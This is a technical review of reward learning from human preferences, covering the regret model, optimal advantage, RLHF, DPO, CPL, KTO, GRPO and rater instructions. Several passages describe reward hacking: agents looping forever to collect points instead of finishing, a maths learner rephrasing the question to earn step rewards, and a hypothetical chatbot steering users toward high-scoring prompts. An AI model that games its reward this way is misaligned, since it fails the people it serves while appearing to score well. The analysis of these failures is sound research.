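### One formula for both models

Both preference models give each step of a segment a number, add the numbers up and compare the totals. If g(s,a) stands for that number, then

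probability of choosing segment 1 = logistic(sum of g over segment 1 − sum of g over segment 2)

If people choose by partial return, g is the reward, but if they choose by regret, it is the optimal advantage, A*. In both cases, the same fitting procedure looks for the g that makes the recorded choices most probable. A designer who assumes partial return when raters choose by regret will therefore estimate A* and treat it as a reward function.

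The designer then runs a reinforcement learning algorithm to find the policy that collects the most g over time. Knox and colleagues compare this with a simpler agent that takes the action with the highest g in each state. This "greedy" agent is correct if g is A*, and it needs no further training.

### Why an exact advantage does no harm

In a task where the agent loses 1 point per move until it reaches a goal, a move towards the goal has an A* of 0. Bumping into a wall has an A* of −1, because it wastes a move. A move away from the goal has an A* of −2, because the agent also needs another move to get back.

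Suppose an agent has the exact A* and adds it up as if it were a reward. Knox and colleagues prove that its best policies are the same as in the original task:

1. No action has an A* above zero, so the agent can never collect a total above zero.
2. Every state has at least one action with an A* of zero, so the agent can always collect exactly zero. That is therefore the best possible total from any state.
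3. Since every next state is worth zero, the long-term value of an action is simply its own A*. The best action is the one with the highest A*, which was already the best action in the original task.

The discount factor has no effect on this result, because it only multiplies the value of the next state, which is zero.

An advantage is also easier to learn from than the original reward, because it already includes each move's long-term consequences. Knox and colleagues tested this with Q-learning on 100 random grids. The agents learned faster from the exact A*, and from an A* fitted to 100,000 error-free simulated choices, than from the task's true rewards. The comparison somewhat favours the advantage, since the researchers had tuned Q-learning on ten fitted advantage functions. An agent that always chose the move with the highest advantage would not have needed this training.

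### The undetermined constant

A fitted function only approximates A*, and one of its errors can be a constant added to every step. If both segments in each pair are equally long, people's choices contain no information about this constant, so more data of the same kind will not remove the error.

The table shows what two possible constants do in the task with the goal.

| | A* | A* + 0.5 | A* + 1.5 |
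|---|---|---|---|
| Move towards the goal | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Bump into a wall | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Move away from the goal | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| One step away and one step back | −2 | −1 | +1 |

The greedy agent goes to the goal whichever column it uses, because the moves rank in the same order in every column. An agent that adds up g also goes to the goal if the constant is 0.5, since every detour lowers its total by 1 point. But if the constant is 1.5, every detour adds 1 point, which creates another positive circuit and lets the agent collect points forever by never arriving.

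A negative constant can make an agent finish too early. In the delivery game, suppose the van is next to a sheep and 11 moves from its destination on ordinary road. Hitting the sheep has an A* of −90. If the constant is −20, hitting the sheep ends the trip with a score of −110. A perfect drive to the destination scores −220, so an agent that maximizes its total score will hit the sheep.

Knox and colleagues tried two ways to remove the constant. The first was to shift the fitted values in each state so that the highest was zero, as it should be for A*. In 90 small grids, the greedy agent and the agent that added up g then performed identically. But Knox and colleagues advise against the shift in practice, because it could change which policy is best if people actually choose by partial return.

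The second was to let segments continue after the task had ended, with a value of zero for each step spent waiting. Suppose one segment shows three perfect moves, and another shows a van arriving on its first move and then waiting for two steps. Both have zero regret, so people should choose each equally often. A constant c would add 3c to the first segment but only c to the second, so the predicted choices would be unequal unless c were zero. Such comparisons therefore give the algorithm information about the constant.

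In 30 random grids, including the waiting steps brought the highest value in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. Without them, the agent that added up g performed poorly. The greedy agent did about as well with or without them. (One of the paper's captions has the two agents the other way round, but the main text and an appendix agree on this result.)

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) cites the theoretical result in a more general form. It says the learned reward approximates the optimal advantage, and that maximising it still leads to an equivalent optimal policy. The proof guarantees this only if the highest learned reward in every state is zero, which is true of A* but not necessarily of an approximation.

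### Loops that earn more than finishing

Even with the waiting steps, the two agents sometimes performed differently. Knox and colleagues traced the difference to loops.

In a task without chance or discounting, the exact A* cannot make a loop look better than it is. The A* of a move is its reward plus the change in the value of the agent's position:

A*(s,a) = r + V*(s′) − V*(s)

Over a whole loop, the changes in value cancel and only the true rewards remain, so if every loop in the task loses points, every loop also has a negative total under A*. The errors in a fitted function g may not cancel. An agent that maximizes the sum of g will try to finish if every loop has a negative total, but a single loop with a positive total is enough to make it go on forever.

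Whether this bias is harmful depends on the task. The table shows which agent should do at least as well as the other.

| Under the fitted function | Best to finish the task | Best to go on forever |
|---|---|---|
| At least one loop has a positive total | Greedy agent | Agent that adds up g |
| Every loop has a negative total | Agent that adds up g | Greedy agent |

(The paper's own table has these entries reversed, which contradicts the explanation printed below it.)

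Knox and colleagues tested the prediction in 90 grids, each one or two squares wide and three to five squares high. The best policy was to finish in 60 of them and to continue forever in the other 30. The agents learned from 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated choices between segments of one or two steps, with or without random errors in the choices. The two agents performed equally well in 1,005 of the 1,080 runs. Of the 75 runs in which they differed, 73 matched the prediction, and in the other two both agents were close to optimal.

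This test is not fully independent, because Knox and colleagues arrived at the prediction by studying 90 small grids, apparently the same ones. But the prediction also follows from the arithmetic of the loop totals, so there is little reason to doubt it. The results are weaker evidence of how often the problem would arise in larger tasks. Knox and colleagues could not explain what determines the sign of the largest loop total, and they warn designers not to rely on it.

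### Choosing an agent without knowing how people choose

So far the greedy agent looks like the better choice, but only if the raters choose by regret. If they choose by partial return, g is a reward, and acting greedily on it is a serious mistake. In the delivery game, a greedy van would prefer any square with a coin to an ordinary step towards its destination. An agent that adds up g would act correctly under partial return and often well enough under regret. Knox and colleagues see this as a practical advantage of the usual method, even though they think it is wrong to assume that people choose by partial return.

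However, all the choices in these experiments came from programs that followed the regret model exactly, and people do not. If people judged single moves with the weights that Knox and colleagues fitted to human choices in 2022, the function would be

g = r − 0.53 V*(s) + 0.94 V*(s′)

The position values no longer cancel around a loop. Suppose the van moves back and forth between two squares of ordinary road that are 11 and 12 moves from the destination, with values of 40 and 39. Each lap loses 2 dollars and has an A* total of −2, but its total under g is about 30. A van that maximizes the sum of g would therefore never finish its delivery. A greedy van would still drive sensibly, because the starting position is the same for every move it compares.

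Knox and colleagues did not observe the possible failure shown by this calculation. The weights come from judgments of three-move segments, and people may weigh single moves differently. The partial return method also produced good driving when trained on the full set of human choices.

### A whole response as one action

Knox and colleagues also use the theory to reinterpret how companies fine-tune language models. In a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and an action is a whole response. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, so each segment contains a single action. The company then trains the language model to score highly on the resulting reward model without counting the scores of later responses in the same conversation, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0.

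This one-step treatment is odd if the score is a reward. In a task with several steps, rewards are normally added up over the whole task, and ChatGPT and DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow both hold conversations of many turns. Knox and colleagues call the one-step treatment "an unexplained decision". The raters' choices cannot justify it. As Knox and colleagues had shown in 2022, the partial return of a single action is just its immediate reward, so every discount factor predicts the same choices. A company could use the same reward model with a discount factor γ of 0 or 0.9 and might get two different chatbots, and the data would not show which one its raters wanted.

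If the raters choose by regret, the company's reward model is an estimate of A*. The best response is the one with the highest A*, and its score already includes the effect on the rest of the conversation. The company can therefore treat each response as a one-step problem without assuming that γ is 0, and it can keep the same training code.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to fix a program but does not say what is going wrong. One response guesses at the problem, and another asks for the error message. The question may deserve a low score as an immediate reward because it has not fixed anything yet, but if the score is an advantage, a rater can give the question credit for the better answer it makes possible.

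This interpretation explains the method consistently, but it is not evidence that people who rate text think this way. Knox and colleagues ran no experiments with language models, and their evidence that people choose by regret comes from the delivery game. For a task with only one response, such as summarising an article, the two interpretations predict the same choices because there is no later conversation.

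Here the whole response is a single action, although a language model produces it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many systems train this process with a reinforcement learning algorithm that gives no reward until the last token, so earlier tokens get credit for what follows. Knox and colleagues treat this as a way to choose one response from a vast number of possible ones. The user does not reply until the response is complete, so setting γ to 0 leaves out later turns of the conversation, not later tokens.

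Neither the undetermined constant nor loops do any harm when training stops at one response, since the agent never adds up its scores. Both could matter if a company used the same reward model to train a chatbot over whole conversations. When raters only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own undetermined constant, because adding 5 to the score of every response to that prompt changes none of the predicted choices. A chatbot trained to maximize its total score could then raise that total by steering users towards prompts that happen to have high constants.

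For training over several turns, Knox and colleagues suggest using the regret model to learn an actual reward function, but acknowledge that this is still a research challenge for tasks as complex as conversation. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* instead uses regret directly in the objective that trains the language model.

### The parallel with TAMER

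TAMER also learns a function of the state and action from human judgments, then takes the action with the highest value. Knox and Stone noted in 2014 that, because the discount factor γ is 0, TAMER's model of human reward is also an action-value function. In both TAMER and the regret interpretation of RLHF, the person has already considered the action's consequences, so the agent does not have to. Adding the same constant to every value doesn't change either agent's choices.

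Knox and Stone noted that a reward model used with γ at 0 can represent a policy but not the goal behind it. Their frogs trained this way learned where to turn and were mostly lost when the route changed. A fitted A* has the same problem, since it describes good actions only for the environment the raters had in mind. Knox and colleagues mention this as a reason to learn a true reward function, which may still be useful when the environment changes.

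Both the exact A* and TAMER's model can be used as a reward with γ = 0, but for different reasons. The exact A* leads to the same policies under any discount factor. The stored mountain car models showed that the discount factor matters a great deal for TAMER's model. Most of the trainers' feedback was positive, whereas A* is never above zero, so TAMER needs γ to be 0. A fitted A* with a large positive constant added would also need γ to be 0.

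The excess praise and the undetermined constant also have different causes, so they need different remedies. The excess praise is in TAMER's data, so a more accurate model of the trainer will reproduce it. The constant cancels out in pairwise choices, so its value depends on how the fitting procedure happens to settle. Knox and Stone's frogs already treated the end of the task as worth zero, so assigning it that value would not have helped them. It does help with pairwise choices to set the value after the end to zero, because comparisons with finished segments then make it possible to estimate how large the other values should be.

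The regret interpretation explains why a rater's judgment can account for future outcomes, but not why a TAMER trainer would raise her standards as the learner improves, because the optimal advantage A* does not depend on the learner.

### From TAMER to regret

Knox and Stone, who created TAMER, also co-wrote the 2022 and 2023 papers on regret. They had linked positive circuits to human praise ten years before the first of these.

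Neither regret paper cites TAMER, COACH or the work on positive circuits. The 2022 paper does cite two other papers that Knox and Stone wrote with colleagues, one about designing rewards for self-driving cars and one about learning from people's implicit feedback. It cites the second only as an example of a similar study design. The 2022 paper also explains that a constant can make an agent avoid its goal, and it credits earlier work on pairwise preferences with noticing that choices do not reveal the constant. The 2023 paper calls the largest loop total "an understudied factor", although Knox and Stone had already searched trainers' feedback for loops with a positive total.

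Knox and Stone already knew about positive circuits, so "rediscovery" is the wrong word for their return to the problem with a new kind of data. The regret papers may omit the earlier citations only because they were written for researchers who work on pairwise preferences, but those readers would not learn from the reference lists that the problem had a history. The link to COACH is less certain. Neither Knox nor Stone was an author of that work, and the regret papers derive advantage from how far a decision falls short of the best one, without mentioning the learner's current policy.

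## Advantage-based training of language models

RLHF trains a language model to score highly on a reward model without drifting too far from a reference model (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the language model from before this training. Knox and colleagues kept this procedure but reinterpreted the numbers it uses. Other researchers have changed the procedure, and many of the resulting methods contain an advantage, sometimes by design and sometimes as a by-product of the mathematics.

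Every advantage compares an action with the behaviour of some policy. The people who rated MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog seemed to compare its behaviour partly with its own past behaviour. Methods for language models also use the best possible policy, the reference model, or a separate model that tries to finish the same task as the standard. Some use the learner's own average, but an algorithm makes the comparison instead of human raters.

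### From regret to a loss on the policy

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), which Knox also co-wrote, introduces CPL, a method that applies the regret model without first learning a reward. The paper derives a loss that trains the policy directly on people's choices.

CPL starts from the assumption of Knox and colleagues that people tend to choose the segment with less regret, or equivalently the higher total of A*. The obvious next step would be to fit a network to A*, but most functions a network could produce are not the optimal advantage for any reward function. Hejna and colleagues get round this with maximum entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. A number α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy then takes every action some of the time, with probability

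π*(a|s) = exp(A*(s,a) / α)

Taking logarithms gives

A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s)

A* is still Q* − V*, but V* now includes the value of the bonus. In the earlier state with three actions, α = 1 gives these figures:

| | First action | Middle action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ordinary optimal advantage | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Probability under the best varied policy | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
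| Logarithm of that probability | −2.41 | −1.41 | −0.41 |

The logarithms are all 0.41 lower than the ordinary advantages, but the gaps between actions are the same. As α shrinks, the two kinds of advantage become equal.

The loss follows in three steps:

1. Under the regret model, the probability of choosing segment 1 is logistic(total A* of segment 1 − total A* of segment 2).
2. Each A* equals α log π*, so the same probability depends only on how likely the best policy is to take the actions in each segment.
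3. The best policy is unknown, so the algorithm puts the policy it is training, π, in its place and adjusts π until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

For a single choice, the loss is

−log logistic(α Σ γᵗ log π(a|s) over the preferred segment − α Σ γᵗ log π(a|s) over the other)

Suppose α and γ are both 1. The policy gives the two actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.5 each, and the two in the other segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. The products are 0.25 and 0.05, so the predicted probability of the person's choice is 0.25 / 0.30, or 83%. Training raises this probability further by making the preferred actions more likely or the others less likely.

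This also removes the undetermined constant that could make an agent circle forever, because probabilities must add up to 1. Adding 0.5 to every log-probability would multiply every probability by about 1.65, so the total would no longer be 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL always learns the optimal advantage for some reward function, however little data it has. They also prove that it finds the right policy when given unlimited choices from people who follow the regret model.

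With limited data, training may find a bad policy. Suppose people compare only two of three actions and choose each equally often. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these choices perfectly, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which mostly takes the action nobody judged. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the total for the rejected segment by a number below 1, so that giving more probability to actions in the data lowers the loss.

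The standard of comparison in CPL is the optimal policy for the person's own reward function. That policy stays fixed during training, and the learner's probabilities are only a running estimate of it.

### Tests of CPL

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer. The data came from policies that succeeded about half the time. A program that had mastered each task supplied the preferences by estimating the regret of each segment. The main baseline, P-IQL, first fits a reward function and then trains a policy to maximise it. With 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons, CPL did better than earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the policies received numerical descriptions of the scene. When they received images instead, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally on most tasks. CPL used 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, while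 P-IQL used 9.6 million and took 16.5 hours.

The simulated rater followed the regret model, so these results provide little evidence about whether people do. They mainly measure how much P-IQL's second stage hurts its performance. Hejna and colleagues point out that, given such preferences, P-IQL learns an estimate of A* as its reward, which would lead to the right policy if the estimate were exact.

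Hejna and colleagues also used 100 or 500 real human preferences on each of four datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots. Because they had so few preferences, they first trained a model to predict the person's choices between whole segments, then used it to label more data. CPL scored higher than P-IQL on three datasets, including 109.1 against 88.6 on one hopping dataset, but lower on one walking dataset, with 48.3 against 71.6. They suggest that those preferences may not fit the regret model, because a single person produced them by following rules planned in advance. That may be right, but four datasets are too few to establish how people choose.

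### Direct Preference Optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a similar shortcut, DPO, for language models. It starts from the usual training objective, in which the model should earn a high average reward but pays a penalty for departing from the reference model:

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far apart two policies are. It is the average of log(π / π_ref) over responses that π produces. It is zero if the policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

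As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, this objective has an exact solution. For a prompt x and a response y, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. The probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is then

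logistic(β × log-ratio of response 1 − β × log-ratio of response 2)

where the log-ratio of a response is log(π / π_ref). Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made response 1 ten times as likely as it was under the reference model and response 2 a tenth as likely. The difference is 0.1 × log 100 = 0.46, so DPO predicts a 61% chance that the person prefers response 1. As in CPL, training adjusts the policy until such predictions fit the recorded choices.

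Hejna and colleagues show that direct preference optimization (DPO) is a special case of contrastive preference learning (CPL) in which each segment is a single action, the whole response, and the segments being compared start in the same state. In that case, the regret and partial return models of human preference make identical predictions, so DPO's success is not evidence for one over the other.

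### An advantage for every token

A language model chooses one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. They then show that a model trained by DPO has a score for every token, although people judged only complete responses:

β log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

The right-hand side has the same form as the optimal advantage in a deterministic task. V* is the value of a partial text if the best policy completes it, where "best" accounts for the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

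The scores therefore depend on two policies. The optimal policy determines the values, and the reference model determines which tokens score zero, since a token scores zero when both policies give it the same probability. With β = 0.1, a token whose probability rises from 0.1 under the reference model to 0.4 under the optimal policy scores +0.14, while one that falls from 0.5 to 0.1 scores −0.16. An ordinary optimal advantage is never positive, but these scores can be because they leave out the penalty for the token itself. Subtracting that penalty gives every token under the optimal policy a score of exactly zero.

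The step from responses to tokens works because, as with other advantages, the intermediate values cancel when the scores are added up. The value after the last token is zero, so

sum of the token scores = total reward − V*(prompt)

V*(prompt) is the same for both responses in a comparison, so Rafailov and colleagues conclude that replacing the rewards with these advantages changes neither the best policy nor the predicted preferences. The advantages therefore come from the algebra. If a person rated responses purely by the sum of their rewards, the data would be the same, and DPO would still turn it into token-by-token advantages.

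Rafailov and colleagues used a few examples to check whether the scores pick out the right tokens. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and "entry level" to "management". The model's scores singled out the two false statements and stayed similar for most other tokens. Rafailov and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative and call for larger studies.

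They also explain why the responses people preferred often become less likely during DPO training. The average score of responses drawn from the reference model equals −β × KL(π_ref, π), which is zero at the start, when the two models are identical, and negative once they differ. Designers often first train the reference model on the preferred responses, so those responses are typical of it and their average score has to fall. The human choices have not changed, and the gap between preferred and rejected responses still grows, although the scores alone could suggest that someone had raised their standards as the learner improved.

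### Data from different policies

CPL and DPO both assume that every action after a given step will be optimal. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption misleads a learner trained on data from several policies of different quality.

In their example, data from an optimal policy favour the first of two states, with a score of 20, while data from a worse policy favour the second, with a score of 10. Both preferences can be correct, just as a skilled driver may do best on a cliff road that a clumsy driver should avoid. An algorithm that is told which policy produced each segment can model the conflict as a difference in skill. One that assumes every segment came from the optimal policy must treat the conflict as chance, so it learns a wrong model of the environment and may favour the wrong state.

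Cho and colleagues therefore label each segment with the policy that produced it, here written b, and redefine regret:

| | Regret of a step |
|---|---|
| CPL | V*(s) − Q*(s,a) |
| Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL) | V*(s) − Q^b(s,a) |

The optimal policy still sets the standard, but PPL measures against it what policy b would actually achieve after the step. In the maximum entropy setting, the new score of a step is

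α log π*(a|s) − α × (expected divergence between b and π* at later steps)

The first part is the same as in CPL. The second makes the learner more like the policies that produced preferred segments and less like those that produced rejected ones. If the optimal policy produced all the preferred segments, the formula reduces to CPL's. PPL estimates the second part from the remaining steps of the same segment, which avoids running policy b again.

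Under this definition, Q^b includes everything that policy b later does wrong, so without discounting, a mistake on the tenth step of a segment also raises the regret of the nine steps before it. The algorithm therefore counts the mistake ten times, rather than once as under Knox and colleagues' definition of regret. Cho and colleagues report no human data showing which definition is closer to how people judge.

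PPL was tested on the same six robot tasks, again with preferences generated by a program. The mixed datasets combined segments from policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time. The table gives success rates in percent for mixed data with one comparison per segment.

| | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 48.0 | 18.0 | 83.8 |
| Button press | 71.0 | 50.8 | 83.5 |
| Door open | 44.1 | 18.5 | 34.3 |
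| Drawer open | 47.5 | 32.1 | 60.8 |
| Plate slide | 72.0 | 67.3 | 71.2 |
| Sweep into | 64.3 | 55.5 | 63.3 |

PPL beat CPL on every task. P-IQL did better than PPL on three of these six tasks, though only slightly on two, but Cho and colleagues write that PPL consistently outperformed the other methods. PPL used about 6.3% as many parameters as P-IQL.

The mixture of policies explains only part of PPL's lead over CPL. Averaged over the six tasks, PPL led by 26 percentage points with mixed data and by 21 with data from a single source. That single source was far from optimal, so CPL's assumption was wrong there too, but its data contained no conflict between good and bad policies. Another comparison gives more direct evidence that the labels help. When Cho and colleagues replaced the true label with a guess that each segment's policy would always take the actions it took there, performance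 dropped slightly with data from one source and substantially with mixed data.

The argument is weaker for language models. Cho and colleagues note that a response follows directly from the tokens the model chooses, so the environment adds no randomness to which an algorithm could attribute the outcome. A long conversation would reintroduce some randomness, because users reply unpredictably. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) also builds on CPL's regret-based loss, but its formula doesn't include a label for the policy that produced each segment.

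PPL can also learn while it collects new data, with a recent version of the learner as policy b. An action's regret can then change as the learner improves, which none of the other regret models here allow. On five robot tasks, this version of PPL performed about as well as PEBBLE, an established method that learns a reward function and had the benefit of earlier training without feedback.

### Progress as seen by another model

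A model that solves mathematics problems step by step usually finds out only at the end whether its answer was right. Designers would like to score the steps as well. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose that the score of a step should be the change it makes to the chance of a correct final answer. This is the step's advantage. They measure it with a separate model, the prover, which takes over and tries to finish the solution:

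A^μ = (prover's chance of success after the step) − (prover's chance before it)

To produce the training data, the prover finishes each partial solution several times, and a program checks whether its final answers match the known one. Setlur and colleagues then train a "process advantage verifier" to predict the scores. Because no person judges any step, their results are evidence about which step scores help a learner, not about how people give feedback.

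They considered using the learner as the prover, which would make the score A^π, the quantity that COACH takes from a human trainer. But ordinary policy-gradient training on final answers already estimates Q^π from those answers, and subtracting V^π does not change the average update. Adding α times the learner's own advantage would therefore only make the same update larger. This argument does not apply to COACH, which has no final answers to learn from and depends on the trainer for its estimate of the advantage.

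A very strong prover doesn't help either. If the learner merely restates the question, the prover can solve the problem just as well as before, so the step scores zero. A good step also scores close to zero, because the prover could already solve the problem without it. Setlur and colleagues often used a prover that makes K attempts with the learner's starting model and keeps the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows how provers of different strengths would score a good step that raises p from 0.1 to 0.2.

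| Attempts | Success before the step | Success after the step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Four attempts also worked best in Setlur and colleagues' search experiments with the smallest model. A weaker model can be a useful prover for a stronger one. When they trained models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, the 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both.

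The experiments used MATH, a set of competition problems, for training and testing. When a verifier guided the search for a solution, accuracy was more than 8% higher than when an ordinary model picked the best of many complete solutions. In reinforcement learning, using step scores raised accuracy over using final answers alone, by more than 6% according to the abstract and more than 7% according to the main text. It also took about a sixth to a fifth as much data to reach the same accuracy.

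Like TAMER, the algorithm applies each score only to the step it belongs to, as if γ were 0 for this part of the reward. If it added up the scores over a whole solution, they would cancel to the final result minus the prover's chance of success at the start, and the steps would add no new preference between solutions. Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding each step with a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in it. The learner then only rephrased the question repeatedly, because each restatement kept the chance of success high and so earned a reward. Knox and Stone's frogs could earn praise by circling in much the same way.

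The learner is scored against a frozen model, the prover. It outperformed the prover within a few updates, yet the prover's scores continued to help. Setlur and colleagues expected that updating the prover during training would help more, but they could not run that experiment.

### A reference point that follows the learner

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a language model on single responses that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) base it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make decisions about uncertain outcomes. According to this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and losses usually weigh more than equal gains.

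KTO gives each response the log-ratio r = log(π / π_ref), as in DPO but without β. Its reference point is

z₀ = KL(π, π_ref)

This is the average log-ratio of the responses the learner currently produces. The difference r − z₀ therefore compares a response with the learner's own average, so it has the form of A^π for a task with one step. The value of a response is

logistic(β(r − z₀)) if people marked it desirable

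logistic(β(z₀ − r)) if they marked it undesirable

and training tries to raise these values. A designer can give the two kinds of response different weights.

Calculating z₀ exactly would require the learner to generate many new responses, which is slow. KTO instead takes a small batch of training examples and pairs each prompt with the response to a different prompt. It averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. If four pairs have log-ratios of 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0, the estimate of z₀ is 0.1 for every example in the batch. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased, but argue that a person's reference point would be biased too, because people give too much weight to the outputs they have rated recently. The viewers in Ramesh and colleagues' study behaved somewhat like this when they rated a player lower after watching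 an expert.

The reference point, z₀, moves with the learner because the algorithm recalculates it for each batch using the current policy. However, if the designer has already trained the model on the same desirable responses and uses the result as the reference model, z₀ quickly approaches zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that one can then set it to zero.

KTO always makes a desirable response more likely, whatever the learner's average is, because the algorithm treats z₀ as a constant when it calculates each update. A trainer with rising standards, by contrast, might start to criticize responses they once praised. Changes in z₀ affect only the size of the update. With β = 0.1, a desirable response whose log-ratio is 20 above z₀ has 42% as much influence as one exactly at z₀. If the learner's average then rises by 20, the response regains its full influence. So as the average rises,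 the learner must raise a desirable response's log-ratio further before KTO stops learning from it.

In one set of tests, removing z₀ lowered KTO's score from 53.5 to 49.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 52.6 to 49.0 on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It made almost no difference on two other tests. DPO scored 40.0 on GSM8K, so most of KTO's advantage there has some other cause. Ethayarajh and colleagues took their model of human judgment from experiments with monetary gambles and did not test whether people who rate a chatbot's answers compare them with its average answer.

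### Baselines in PPO and GRPO

The standard form of RLHF uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the reward in PPO consists of the reward model's score at the last token and a term at each token that discourages departures from the reference model.

PPO converts this reward into an advantage for each token. Alongside the policy, it trains a value function, which predicts how much reward the policy will collect from each point in the text onward. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the policy and the value function learn from the same reward model. A token's advantage is an estimate of how much better or worse it turned out than the value function predicted. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less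 likely.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) leaves out the value function. It samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's average and usually divides by its standard deviation:

advantage of a response = (its score − group average) / group standard deviation

The example below follows a response that always scores 2, in groups of four from different stages of training.

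| Stage of training | Scores of the other three | Group average | Advantage of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | +1.41 |
| Middle | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Late | 3, 3, 4 | 3 | −1.41 |

The sign changes, as it did for the middle of the three actions at the start when the learner went from beginner to expert. A language model trained with GRPO or PPO therefore receives feedback that depends on its current policy, but the algorithm makes the comparison. The reward model scores the response 2 throughout, and the people whose judgments trained it may have finished judging before the learner produced any of these responses.

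In COACH, the trainer has to estimate the learner's usual behaviour. GRPO measures it directly by sampling from the learner and scoring every sample with the same reward model, so a tired or inattentive rater cannot distort the baseline during training.

The baseline also adds no new information about what people want. As in the derivation of COACH, it leaves the average update unchanged and mainly reduces noise. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which does change the average update by giving some prompts more weight than others.) A human trainer who raises her standards might be telling the learner what to work on next, whereas a rising group average only reflects higher scores under the same reward model.

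## What language-model raters are asked to judge

PPO and GRPO compute advantages from the scores of a reward model, which is trained on people's judgments. Trainers in the older experiments watched one dog, robot or Tetris player and could praise or criticise it at any moment. Language-model raters have a narrower job. They usually read finished responses and say which is better. This format avoids some of the older problems, although researchers chose it for other reasons.

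### From video clips to chatbots

The raters in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* were mostly contractors. They compared pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. Those who judged Atari clips first played the game for five minutes. Their instructions were to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." They were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and how many lives it had left.

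Raters who followed this wording would judge something close to partial return. It resembles the question about immediate outcomes that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used to get raters to judge partial return. Raters may not have followed it strictly. In the racing game Enduro, they tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the agent trained on their choices did better than one trained on the game's score. They may have rewarded progress because they expected it to lead to overtaking, or because they valued it for itself.

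In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Their raters first wrote down what they took each summary to mean without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguous wording. They then compared the summaries. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to judge responses to a much wider range of requests. The table shows what each group of raters did.

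| Task | What raters saw | What they recorded | What the reward model learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and Atari games, 2017 | Two clips of 1 to 2 seconds | Left, right, tie or "can't tell" | Choices and ties |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | A post and two summaries | Their confidence that one was better, on a 9-point scale | Which summary they preferred |
| Following instructions, 2022 | A prompt and 4 to 9 responses | A score from 1 to 7 for each response, then a ranking | Every pair in the ranking, except ties |

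A ranking of four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Ouyang and colleagues also collected absolute scores, but trained the reward model only on comparisons.

Chatbot developers also asked raters to choose between two responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chose the more helpful and honest response, or the more harmful one when their job was to provoke bad behaviour. The annotators for *Llama 2* (2023) chose the better response.

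The instructions for rating language models focus less on immediate outcomes than those for rating video clips. For difficult cases in their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to consider which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. They also listed asking for clarification of a confusing request as an example of helpful behaviour. These instructions fit Knox and colleagues' suggestion that raters can already take a response's consequences into account when they judge it.

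### Generous raters and long answers

If a rater is equally generous to both responses, comparing them removes the positive bias that led the frog and mountain-car agents to avoid their goals, because the bias adds the same amount to each response and cancels out.

Because comparisons do not determine a reward model's zero point, Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting their model so that responses written by their raters scored zero on average. Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. In both cases, zero represented a typical human-written response, regardless of how well the learner performed.

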